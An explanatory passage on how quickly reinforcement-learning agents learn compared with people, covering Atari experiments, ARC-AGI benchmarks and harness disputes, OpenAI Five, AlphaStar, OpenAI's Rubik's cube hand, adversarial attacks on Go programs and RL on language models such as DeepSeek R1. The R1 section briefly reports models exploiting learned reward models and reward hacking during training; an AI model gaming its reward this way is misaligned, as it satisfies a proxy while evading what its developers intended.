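Players without a video or manual took about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Tsividis and colleagues inferred that people used the manual to build a model of the game, since it contained no moves to copy, whereas people who watched a video might just have copied what they saw. Blurring the birds and fish made no detectable difference, and they concluded that knowing what particular objects are matters little. The test was mild, since players could still recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo.

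### Taking the cues away

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues wrote a game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
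|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
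| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

Recognizing the objects helped players in this game because it revealed the goal. Nearly everyone in the original version went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. More general expectations mattered even more. People slowed down most when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike.

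To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained an RL agent with a curiosity bonus on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects or their meaning made no significant difference to the agent. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the experience it needed, probably because convolution builds in the assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. These results are averages over only the five successful runs for each version.

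In an early version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the visual cues in the larger game made people about 11 times slower. The two games aren't directly comparable, and the 20-minute average may be too low because many people gave up. Still, visual cues probably explain only part of the difference between people and the agent. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow means left and that games have goals.

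Such knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess or find rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random earned almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Counting the practice people had already had

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that people and DQN aren't doing the same task when they learn Frostbite, because a person has already spent years on other problems and DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn as they do shouldn't either.

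Counting people's earlier experience changes the comparison considerably. A 20-year-old awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, over 100 times DQN's 924, and evolution shaped people long before that. But people can use the same experience for every game they play, whereas DQN needed a separate 924 hours for each of 49 games, about 45,000 in all, and would have needed another 924 for a fiftieth.

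DeepMind's researchers accepted that early deep RL was slow but denied that it had to be. *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) gave two reasons why it was slow. A network has to change its weights in small steps, or new lessons overwrite old ones. It also has weak *inductive bias*, meaning it starts by treating a huge range of patterns as possible and needs a lot of data to rule out the wrong ones.

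An agent can avoid the small steps by storing past situations with the rewards that followed. In a new situation, it estimates the value of each option from the most similar stored cases, so one lucky success can affect its next choice. The agent still has to learn, slowly, which situations count as similar.

Botvinick and colleagues recommended getting stronger inductive bias through meta-learning, which Irpan and Kurenkov had also hoped would help. They illustrated it with a classic experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey had six tries at choosing between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, before a new pair replaced them. After many pairs, the monkeys had learned how the problem worked, so they guessed on the first try and then chose correctly on the other five.

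A neural network with a memory, trained by RL on a long series of such problems, learned to do the same. In related tests with two slot machines, the trained network could find the better machine even with its weights frozen, because it kept track of the results in its activity. Slow training on many problems had taught it to learn new ones quickly. Botvinick and colleagues argued that fast learning always depends on some kind of slower learning, the slowest being evolution.

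By this stage, both sides agreed that quick learning requires prior knowledge, but they disagreed about how a machine could get it. Lake and colleagues doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks would be enough. They suspected that adjusting the weights of a fixed network might never produce the right kind of knowledge, however much data it had. The monkey problem doesn't settle this, because each new pair of objects was so similar to the last. Botvinick and colleagues themselves said it was an open question whether their methods would work in environments as rich as those people deal with.

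### Learning Atari in two hours

Other researchers made agents learn faster without first training them on other tasks. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which, like its predecessor MuZero, has a built-in tree search but learns its own model of each game. After two hours of play, about as much practice as DeepMind's human tester had, its median score across 26 games was 116% of the human score, and its mean was 190%. DQN's median on the same games was 96%, after 500 times as much play. Irpan had complained in 2018 that Rainbow needed 83 hours of play.

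*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) describes BBF, which reached similar overall results without a model of the game or a search. It learns action values much as DQN does, but with a larger network and several changes that help it learn more from the same frames.

EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games and BBF on 12. Their human-normalised scores were very uneven, with BBF at about 1,280% on Breakout but 14% on Alien, and EfficientZero at about 1,430% and 8%. The 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge. These agents largely answer the complaint that deep RL needs hundreds of hours to reach a human score, but they don't match how quickly people learn in their first minutes of play, when Tsividis's volunteers had caught up with the tester on three games out of four.

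Tsividis and another group of colleagues took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). Their agent, EMPA, assumes from the start that a game consists of kinds of objects that move, collide and sometimes pursue goals, and it receives the objects directly instead of finding them in pixels. It infers the rules of a new game as a short program, explores to resolve uncertainty about them, and plans by running the program. The researchers reported that EMPA learned 90 Atari-style games in minutes, about as efficiently as people.

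A review on the Alignment Forum, *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, called EMPA's approach immature. To keep computation manageable, the designers had hard-coded parts of the agent and tuned it to games they wrote themselves. The reviewer thought the method wouldn't be feasible on real Atari games. EMPA is good evidence that the right prior knowledge makes learning fast, but its designers had to supply that knowledge.

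### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

EMPA needed less practice than EfficientZero but started with more knowledge, so neither scores nor hours of play are enough to compare them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a measure that takes account of both. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that a designer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce as much of it as they like. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula averages the following over a range of tasks:

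$$\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are what the system knew about the task in advance, *experience* is the information it gained from practice, and *generalisation difficulty* is how much the test differs from that practice. By this measure, a system that doubles its score by practising a hundred times as long is less intelligent, even though it is more skilled.

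Nobody can measure a person's priors in bits, so Chollet designed a test that holds them roughly constant. The puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, need only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

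The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of short programs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026, and 90.4% on a harder second version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects these scores partly reflect practice. A developer can have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or which test it was taking.

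### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's next test, a set of new games that is much closer to the Atari experiments. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers allowed no letters, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys, so the games leave out many of the cues that helped Dubey's players.

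The score depends on how few actions the player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, if a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

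People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When it was released in March 2026, no leading AI model reached 1%, and the April revision of the paper listed Claude Opus 4.6 as the best, with 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of test conditions and 99.9% under different ones. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures on 28 October.

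The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the program that connects a model to the game and controls what information is kept between turns. The foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the harness threw away the reasoning of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from the record. Correcting both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

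Preserving Astra's reasoning improved its score more than extra thinking did. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even on the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result on the standard harness. Chollet accepted settings like preserved reasoning as fair, as long as they are available to all customers and nobody designed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

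People taking the test remember their own reasoning, so Astra's 99.9% is arguably the better score to compare with theirs. For measuring progress since March, 62.7% is the right figure. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra also finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and used about half as many actions on average. On these games, an AI system needed less practice than people did, the reverse of what Lake and colleagues had found with Frostbite. Astra's notes contained compact records of objects, rules and planned moves, which looks a lot like the model building Lake and colleagues had called for, though notes are only partial evidence of how the network works inside.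 EMPA's designers had hand-coded a theory of games and suspected that training alone couldn't produce such knowledge. Nobody hand-coded one for Astra, so its results weaken that suspicion.

The result is harder to judge by Chollet's formula, because Astra's prior knowledge came from training on an enormous scale, including pretraining on text. Some of that training may have been aimed at games like these. The Decoder raised this possibility about Opus 5, whose developers could study the format of ARC-AGI-3 before finishing the model. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics, but scored below the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to its score.

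*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of Chollet's approach, arguing that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either. The foundation's games have fixed goals and no chance events, and it is now considering how to test open-ended invention.

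## Disputes over AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Rubik's cube hand

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the program that connected it to the games. People had already argued about similar test conditions in three of deep RL's most famous demonstrations, which OpenAI and DeepMind gave in 2018 and 2019.

A public demonstration can show that a result is possible under particular conditions, which is useful to know, especially if experts had thought the result was years away. But a match or a video is weak evidence of how often a system would succeed, and even weaker evidence of how it would do under other conditions. The conditions of the demonstration therefore matter, as does whether the audience knew about them.

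### OpenAI Five's version of Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controlled all five heroes on a team. It chose an action about 7.5 times a second, or some 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

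At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values directly from the game, such as the health and position of every visible unit, instead of reading the screen. A human player can find almost all of this information too, but only by moving around the map and clicking on things. OpenAI said it chose this design because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed. It didn't think the difference biased the comparison with human players much.

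OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while a typical human takes about 250. The difference is small, but a person who is busy elsewhere on the map reacts late, and the program's reaction time stayed the same whatever was happening. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes from nearly identical observations, so they needed less communication than human teammates do.

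OpenAI also simplified the game, supporting only 17 of the 117 heroes and removing four items that let a player control several units at once. If each hero can appear only once in a game, 17 heroes allow about 5 million pairings of two teams, and 117 allow about $2 \times 10^{16}$. Hand-written code bought items, controlled the courier that delivers them and chose the order in which heroes gained abilities.

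The learning method was ordinary. OpenAI used PPO with a shaped reward, which team members designed from their own knowledge of the game and which gave points for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. The scale of training was unusual. It took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to a machine doing $10^{15}$ calculations a second for 770 days.

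At that scale, PPO worked with much longer delays between action and reward than many researchers were used to. A discount factor of 0.9993 gave the agent a horizon of about 1,400 steps, or three minutes of game time, whereas training Tessler's hopping robot had become unstable with horizons much beyond 100 steps. A skilled agent improved further when OpenAI continued training it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

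### From two defeats to 7,000 public games

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese veterans. Berner and colleagues' account of its playing style describes a weakness early in training but doesn't discuss those two matches. At that stage, the program went for big group fights, which could win a game in under 20 minutes, but it had no way to recover if it fell behind.

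On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch in the final version of the environment. After two months of training, using a fifth of the first agent's compute, it won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Two runs are a small sample, but the second makes it unlikely that the result depended on a lucky random seed.

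OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that winning a single match doesn't prove a program can handle everything people might try, so they let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. OpenAI counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without them the rate is still 99%.

OpenAI Five's 42 defeats were to 29 different teams, so 13 of them were to teams that had already beaten it. Since the program beat nearly everyone, these repeat wins suggest that a few teams had found an approach they could reuse, though some may just have been very good.

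OpenAI had itself announced the limits on heroes and items, so the dispute was over how much they mattered. DeepMind's researchers, whose own program was then in the news, pointed out that OpenAI Five used simplified rules and hand-coded parts and didn't have to manage a camera. Irpan's list of conditions that favour deep RL also included a simplified problem. OpenAI never met the objection, because it ended the project in 2019 with the limit of 17 heroes still in place.

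Berner and colleagues guessed that their methods could solve any two-team contest like Dota 2 that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations. Even if they were right, most of the work people do doesn't fit that description.

### AlphaStar's speed

DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Each player chooses one of three species, called races, and most of the map is hidden until their units explore it. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post of 24 January, announced that the program had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind had kept the matches secret since they took place in December. TLO was not playing his usual race.

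StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

Many viewers disagreed, because AlphaStar had controlled its units in battle in a way they thought no human could. Boing Boing reported that one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, argued that the program relied on bursts of superhuman speed. AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, and people often click far more than they need to. Pietikäinen guessed that the program had picked up this habit, so DeepMind would have had to allow it more actions, which it could then use for these bursts.

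DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) based on statistics from human players. The program could average 600 APM over any five seconds, but only 300 over a full minute. The five-second cap allowed 50 actions and did not prevent the program from taking most of them within one second. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart, saying that TLO's figure was so high because of how he used his keyboard shortcuts, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

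The most careful analysis came from outside DeepMind. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) used the recordings to examine what each player was doing at top speed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270 and peaked at 495 to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, possibly just to warm up his fingers, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game.

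Korzekwa then compared speeds during battles only. In 15 games between professionals, players' peak speeds in combat, measured over five seconds, were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. One professional won a game without exceeding 215. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and its actions were perfectly accurate. He concluded that its speed had given it a substantial advantage, but he thought it was harder than many critics believed to tell how much of the result was due to speed.

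### The game AlphaStar lost

A human player sees one screenful of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see the rest. In December, AlphaStar saw everything within its units' sight, across the whole map at once. DeepMind disclosed this in its announcement and had already trained a second version that had to move a camera. In DeepMind's internal ratings, this version was almost as strong as the first.

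MaNa beat a prototype of it in a live game on the day of the announcement. According to Korzekwa, MaNa found a way to exploit an obvious failure in how the program managed its units. Korzekwa suspected that the main causes were the camera and a shorter training time, seven days instead of 14. AlphaStar may also have had such weaknesses all along, and MaNa may have needed a few games to find one. DeepMind had used a different agent in every earlier game, so neither player could face the same one twice.

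One loss isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but it cast doubt on the internal ratings. Those ratings came mostly from games between AlphaStar agents, so they could easily fail to reveal a weakness that all the agents shared.

### The version in *Nature*

With advice from TLO, DeepMind changed the conditions before its next test. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in October 2019 as *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

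| Condition | December 2018 | Online games, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map at once, apart from hidden areas | One screen in detail, with an overview map |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, not counting duplicates |
| Races | One | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Anonymous online players |
| Result | Won all 10 games | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |

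These changes addressed the main objections to the first matches. The program still had some advantages, such as selecting units anywhere on the map, but TLO, a co-author of the paper, thought it made no real use of them. DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), quotes him as saying that the program's control was precise but not superhuman. MaNa said in the same post that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

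The *Nature* paper also qualifies what DeepMind had said in January by showing that the interface did affect the results. In smaller experiments, agents did worse with the camera than without it, and much worse when the researchers cut their actions further. But speed wasn't the program's only strength. Agents allowed more actions than the new limit also did worse, perhaps because they spent their training on refining battle tactics and learned fewer strategies.

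Under the new conditions AlphaStar was no longer better than the professionals. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* explained below its headline that the very best were an exception, and Rock Paper Shotgun made the same point. Blizzard, the maker of the game, rates its players so that someone with rating $r_1$ beats someone with rating $r_2$ with a probability of about

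$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar's best race, Protoss, was rated 6,275. Vinyals and colleagues had tested their rating method on TLO's recent online games and got 6,334 for him, which would give AlphaStar a 46% chance of beating him. The earlier version had beaten him five times in a row, though in those games he wasn't playing his best race.

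AlphaStar also relied heavily on human data. Before any RL, the network learned to imitate human games, which alone put it above 84% of players. RL then raised its average rating from about 3,700 to 6,050, enough that the finished agents would almost never lose to the imitator. But RL needed that starting point. In a shorter experiment, agents trained without human data had a test rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's own "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent exploring at random would hardly ever build aircraft and use them well, since that takes thousands of steps in the right order. This is the same problem as in Montezuma's Revenge, and they solved it much as Salimans and Chen did, with human demonstrations.

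### The hand and the cube

OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, first attracted attention in 2018 by turning a block in its fingers to match a target position. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reports that the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling was "kind of amazed" by it. Dactyl had learned the skill by RL entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to the real robot.

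In October 2019 OpenAI announced that the same kind of hand could solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that divided the work between several programs. Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional solver that involves no learning, worked out which faces to turn. A network trained by RL moved the fingers to make each turn. It turned only the top face, so it had to flip the cube before turning any other. A second network, trained on simulated pictures, used three cameras to locate the cube, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips.

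Controlling the hand also required measuring how far each face of the cube had turned. In the most successful tests, sensors inside the cube took these measurements and sent them to the computer by Bluetooth. The researchers had modified a commercial "smart" cube to make its readings more precise. They also tested a version that estimated the angles from the camera images.

To train the finger movements, OpenAI's researchers randomly varied the simulator's physics, a technique called domain randomisation. In earlier work they had set the range of each variation manually, but now a program widened the ranges whenever the network did well enough. They tested each version of the network ten times on one randomly chosen scramble, which took 43 moves (26 face turns and 17 flips). They had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up.

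| Training | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

These rates are very rough because they come from only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for two successes in ten runs from about 3% to 56%. The full scramble was close to the hardest possible, since almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

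The hand can handle each move fairly reliably and still have a low success rate over 43 moves. If every move has the same chance $q$ of success, a 20% success rate means $q^{43} = 0.2$, so $q$ is about 96%. To finish nine scrambles out of ten, the hand would need to get 99.75% of its moves right. If one dropped cube ends the attempt, a skill can look impressive on video and still be far from useful.

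The hand coped with some disturbances it hadn't trained for, including a rubber glove, fingers tied together and pokes from a toy giraffe, though OpenAI didn't measure how well. In a less publicised test, the researchers reran their 2018 block-turning network on the updated robot, and its average fell from 18.8 successful turns to 4.0, presumably because the hand and the simulation had changed. The new method of training with automatic ranges did better, with its best network averaging 32.

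### Marcus's objections and OpenAI's answers

Gary Marcus called OpenAI's announcement misleading and posted a list of its faults on Twitter. According to Design News, he objected mainly to the claim that a neural network had "solved" the cube, because readers would assume it had worked out the moves. An old algorithm had done that. At least one newspaper misunderstood the result this way. Marcus thought the work itself was impressive and suggested that OpenAI should have written about "manipulating" a cube. Critics also complained about the sensors and the low success rate.

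OpenAI had answered most of this criticism in advance. Its announcement, which named Kociemba's algorithm, and its paper both said that an existing solver chose the rotations, as Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* confirms. In the announcement, OpenAI also admitted that the hand succeeded 60% of the time, and only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. The paper explained that the problem was sensing and control, not finding the solution, and described the sensors at length. Critics were therefore pointing out facts that OpenAI had published but many people had missed, whereas with AlphaStar they had to work out themselves how fast it acted in battle.

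Marcus's complaint about the wording was still fair. The title used the word "solving", and OpenAI gave the success rates in its announcement without saying in the same sentence that they came from the cube with sensors. Without those sensors, the hand never completed the full scramble.

His objection about the solver matters less for judging deep RL. The Next Web argued that a hand with general dexterity would be a much greater achievement than a program that solves the puzzle, since computers had been solving it for years. Using the solver let OpenAI concentrate on the part that nobody knew how to program. It was a more serious limitation that months of training had taught the hand to manipulate only one object. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, so no later version resolved the objections about sensors and reliability.

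### Superhuman programs that people can beat

AlphaStar's online games and OpenAI Five's public ones showed how each program did against whoever happened to play it. AlphaStar played anonymously and changed accounts, so few people could study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure whether someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it. They had tried to prevent such exploitation by including agents in training that were used only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

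The best evidence on this question comes from Go, the game that had done most to persuade people of deep RL's promise. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go program that, like AlphaZero, learned mainly by playing itself. Their program won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though it didn't play Go well itself.

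The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs without any training against them, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to KataGo. Human experts could also learn it and beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. By then, Go programs had been stronger than the best human players for years, and nobody had noticed the weakness in ordinary play.

A person who had lost several games to the same trick would look out for it in the next. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so it can repeat a mistake indefinitely unless its developers retrain it. Wang and colleagues found that the basic weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained specifically against their attack.

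Some of the same researchers tested further defences in 2024, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same idea. Go should be one of the easier places to remove such a weakness, because its rules never change and a program can practise against an attacker as often as its developers' resources allow.

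## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

Most of the agents in the 2016–2019 experiments started with random weights and learned from reward. When one failed at Montezuma's Revenge or an altered game of Freeway, critics could blame either learning from reward or starting without prior knowledge. RL on language models is the best later test of their doubts because the network still learns from reward, but only after it has learned to predict trillions of words of text.

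RL began to work on difficult mathematics and programming soon after developers applied it heavily to pretrained models. This suggests that reward isn't simply a poor training signal, since a better starting point shouldn't have fixed that. Researchers still disagree about how much of the resulting ability comes from RL and whether that ability extends beyond the tasks used in training.

### From o1 to agents

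Developers had used RL on chatbots since InstructGPT, but only lightly, to make answers more agreeable to people. OpenAI used RL to improve the reasoning of o1, a model it released in September 2024. o1 solved 79.2% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, along with its weights and a description of its method. The AIME figures above come from its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Other companies soon adopted similar methods. According to Lambert, Alibaba trained its larger Qwen 3 models in much the same stages and trained the small ones to imitate stronger models.

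DeepSeek's R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to check. Developers have since turned to tool use and software engineering. OpenAI's deep research and computer-using agents appeared in early 2025, and agents in 2026, such as Claude Code, can spend hours writing and running programs. The reward for this work can still come from a simple check, such as whether a program passes its tests, but the model takes many actions before receiving it.

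### One step of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online book, illustrates a verifiable reward with a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model may reason in any way, but it must put its final answer in a box. A program reads the box and gives a reward of 1 if it contains 77.

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the program gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then converts each reward into an *advantage*, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

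Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad\text{for a right answer}, \qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \quad\text{for a wrong one}$$

If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

The full objective adds two restraints:

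$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The clipping limits each change, as in PPO. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

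PPO compares an answer's reward with a prediction from a second network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. This network must predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right, which is very hard. GRPO doesn't need the second network, because it uses a group of answers to the same problem to estimate how well the model normally does on it.

### R1-Zero

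Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base. This base model had 671 billion weights and had been trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers skipped the usual supervised training on worked solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It received reward for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model for this training because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit such reward models.

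On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it took a vote among its answers. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants. (Many papers quote an older single-answer score of 71.0%.) As training went on, the model's answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though it was shown no worked examples of this during RL. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

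A simpler problem helps to explain why the answers grew longer. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies models trained to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The training text contains many short answers and a few long ones that work through the string. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are long and always right, and the other 95% are short guesses that are right half the time. About 9.5% of its right answers are then long. If each round of training made long answers as common as they were among the previous round's right answers, more than 98% of the model's answers would be long after ten rounds.

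In this account, RL finds a useful habit that was rare in the text and makes it common. The theory applies only if the long answers are not vanishingly rare at the start. DeepSeek's researchers explain R1-Zero in a similar way, crediting pretraining with supplying plausible solutions for RL to select and improve. The pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add these deliberately.

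R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and alternated supervised training with RL. It used learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

### Yao's missing prior

Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, concluded from such results that "RL finally generalizes" (*The Second Half*, 2025). He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the *priors*, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers had spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then concentrated on environments with Gym and Universe, but its agents never came close to mastering the web, and an agent trained in one domain was no use in another. Yao thinks the missing part was priors, and that language pretraining supplied them.

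Yao had already found that pretraining alone wasn't enough. Around 2019 he applied a language model to text adventure games. The model took millions of steps of RL to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't transfer to others. People can play a new game quite well at once, which Yao attributed to their ability to think before they act. They can work out that a dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that one may be in a locked chest.

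Yao proposes treating thinking as another kind of action. In classical RL this looks like a terrible idea, because it gives the agent endless new options that change nothing in the world. Yao compares it to looking for a million dollars in one of two boxes, then having an infinite number of empty boxes added. Choosing at random becomes hopeless, but an agent that has read about many similar situations has some idea of which boxes to open. Thinking lets it apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar task.

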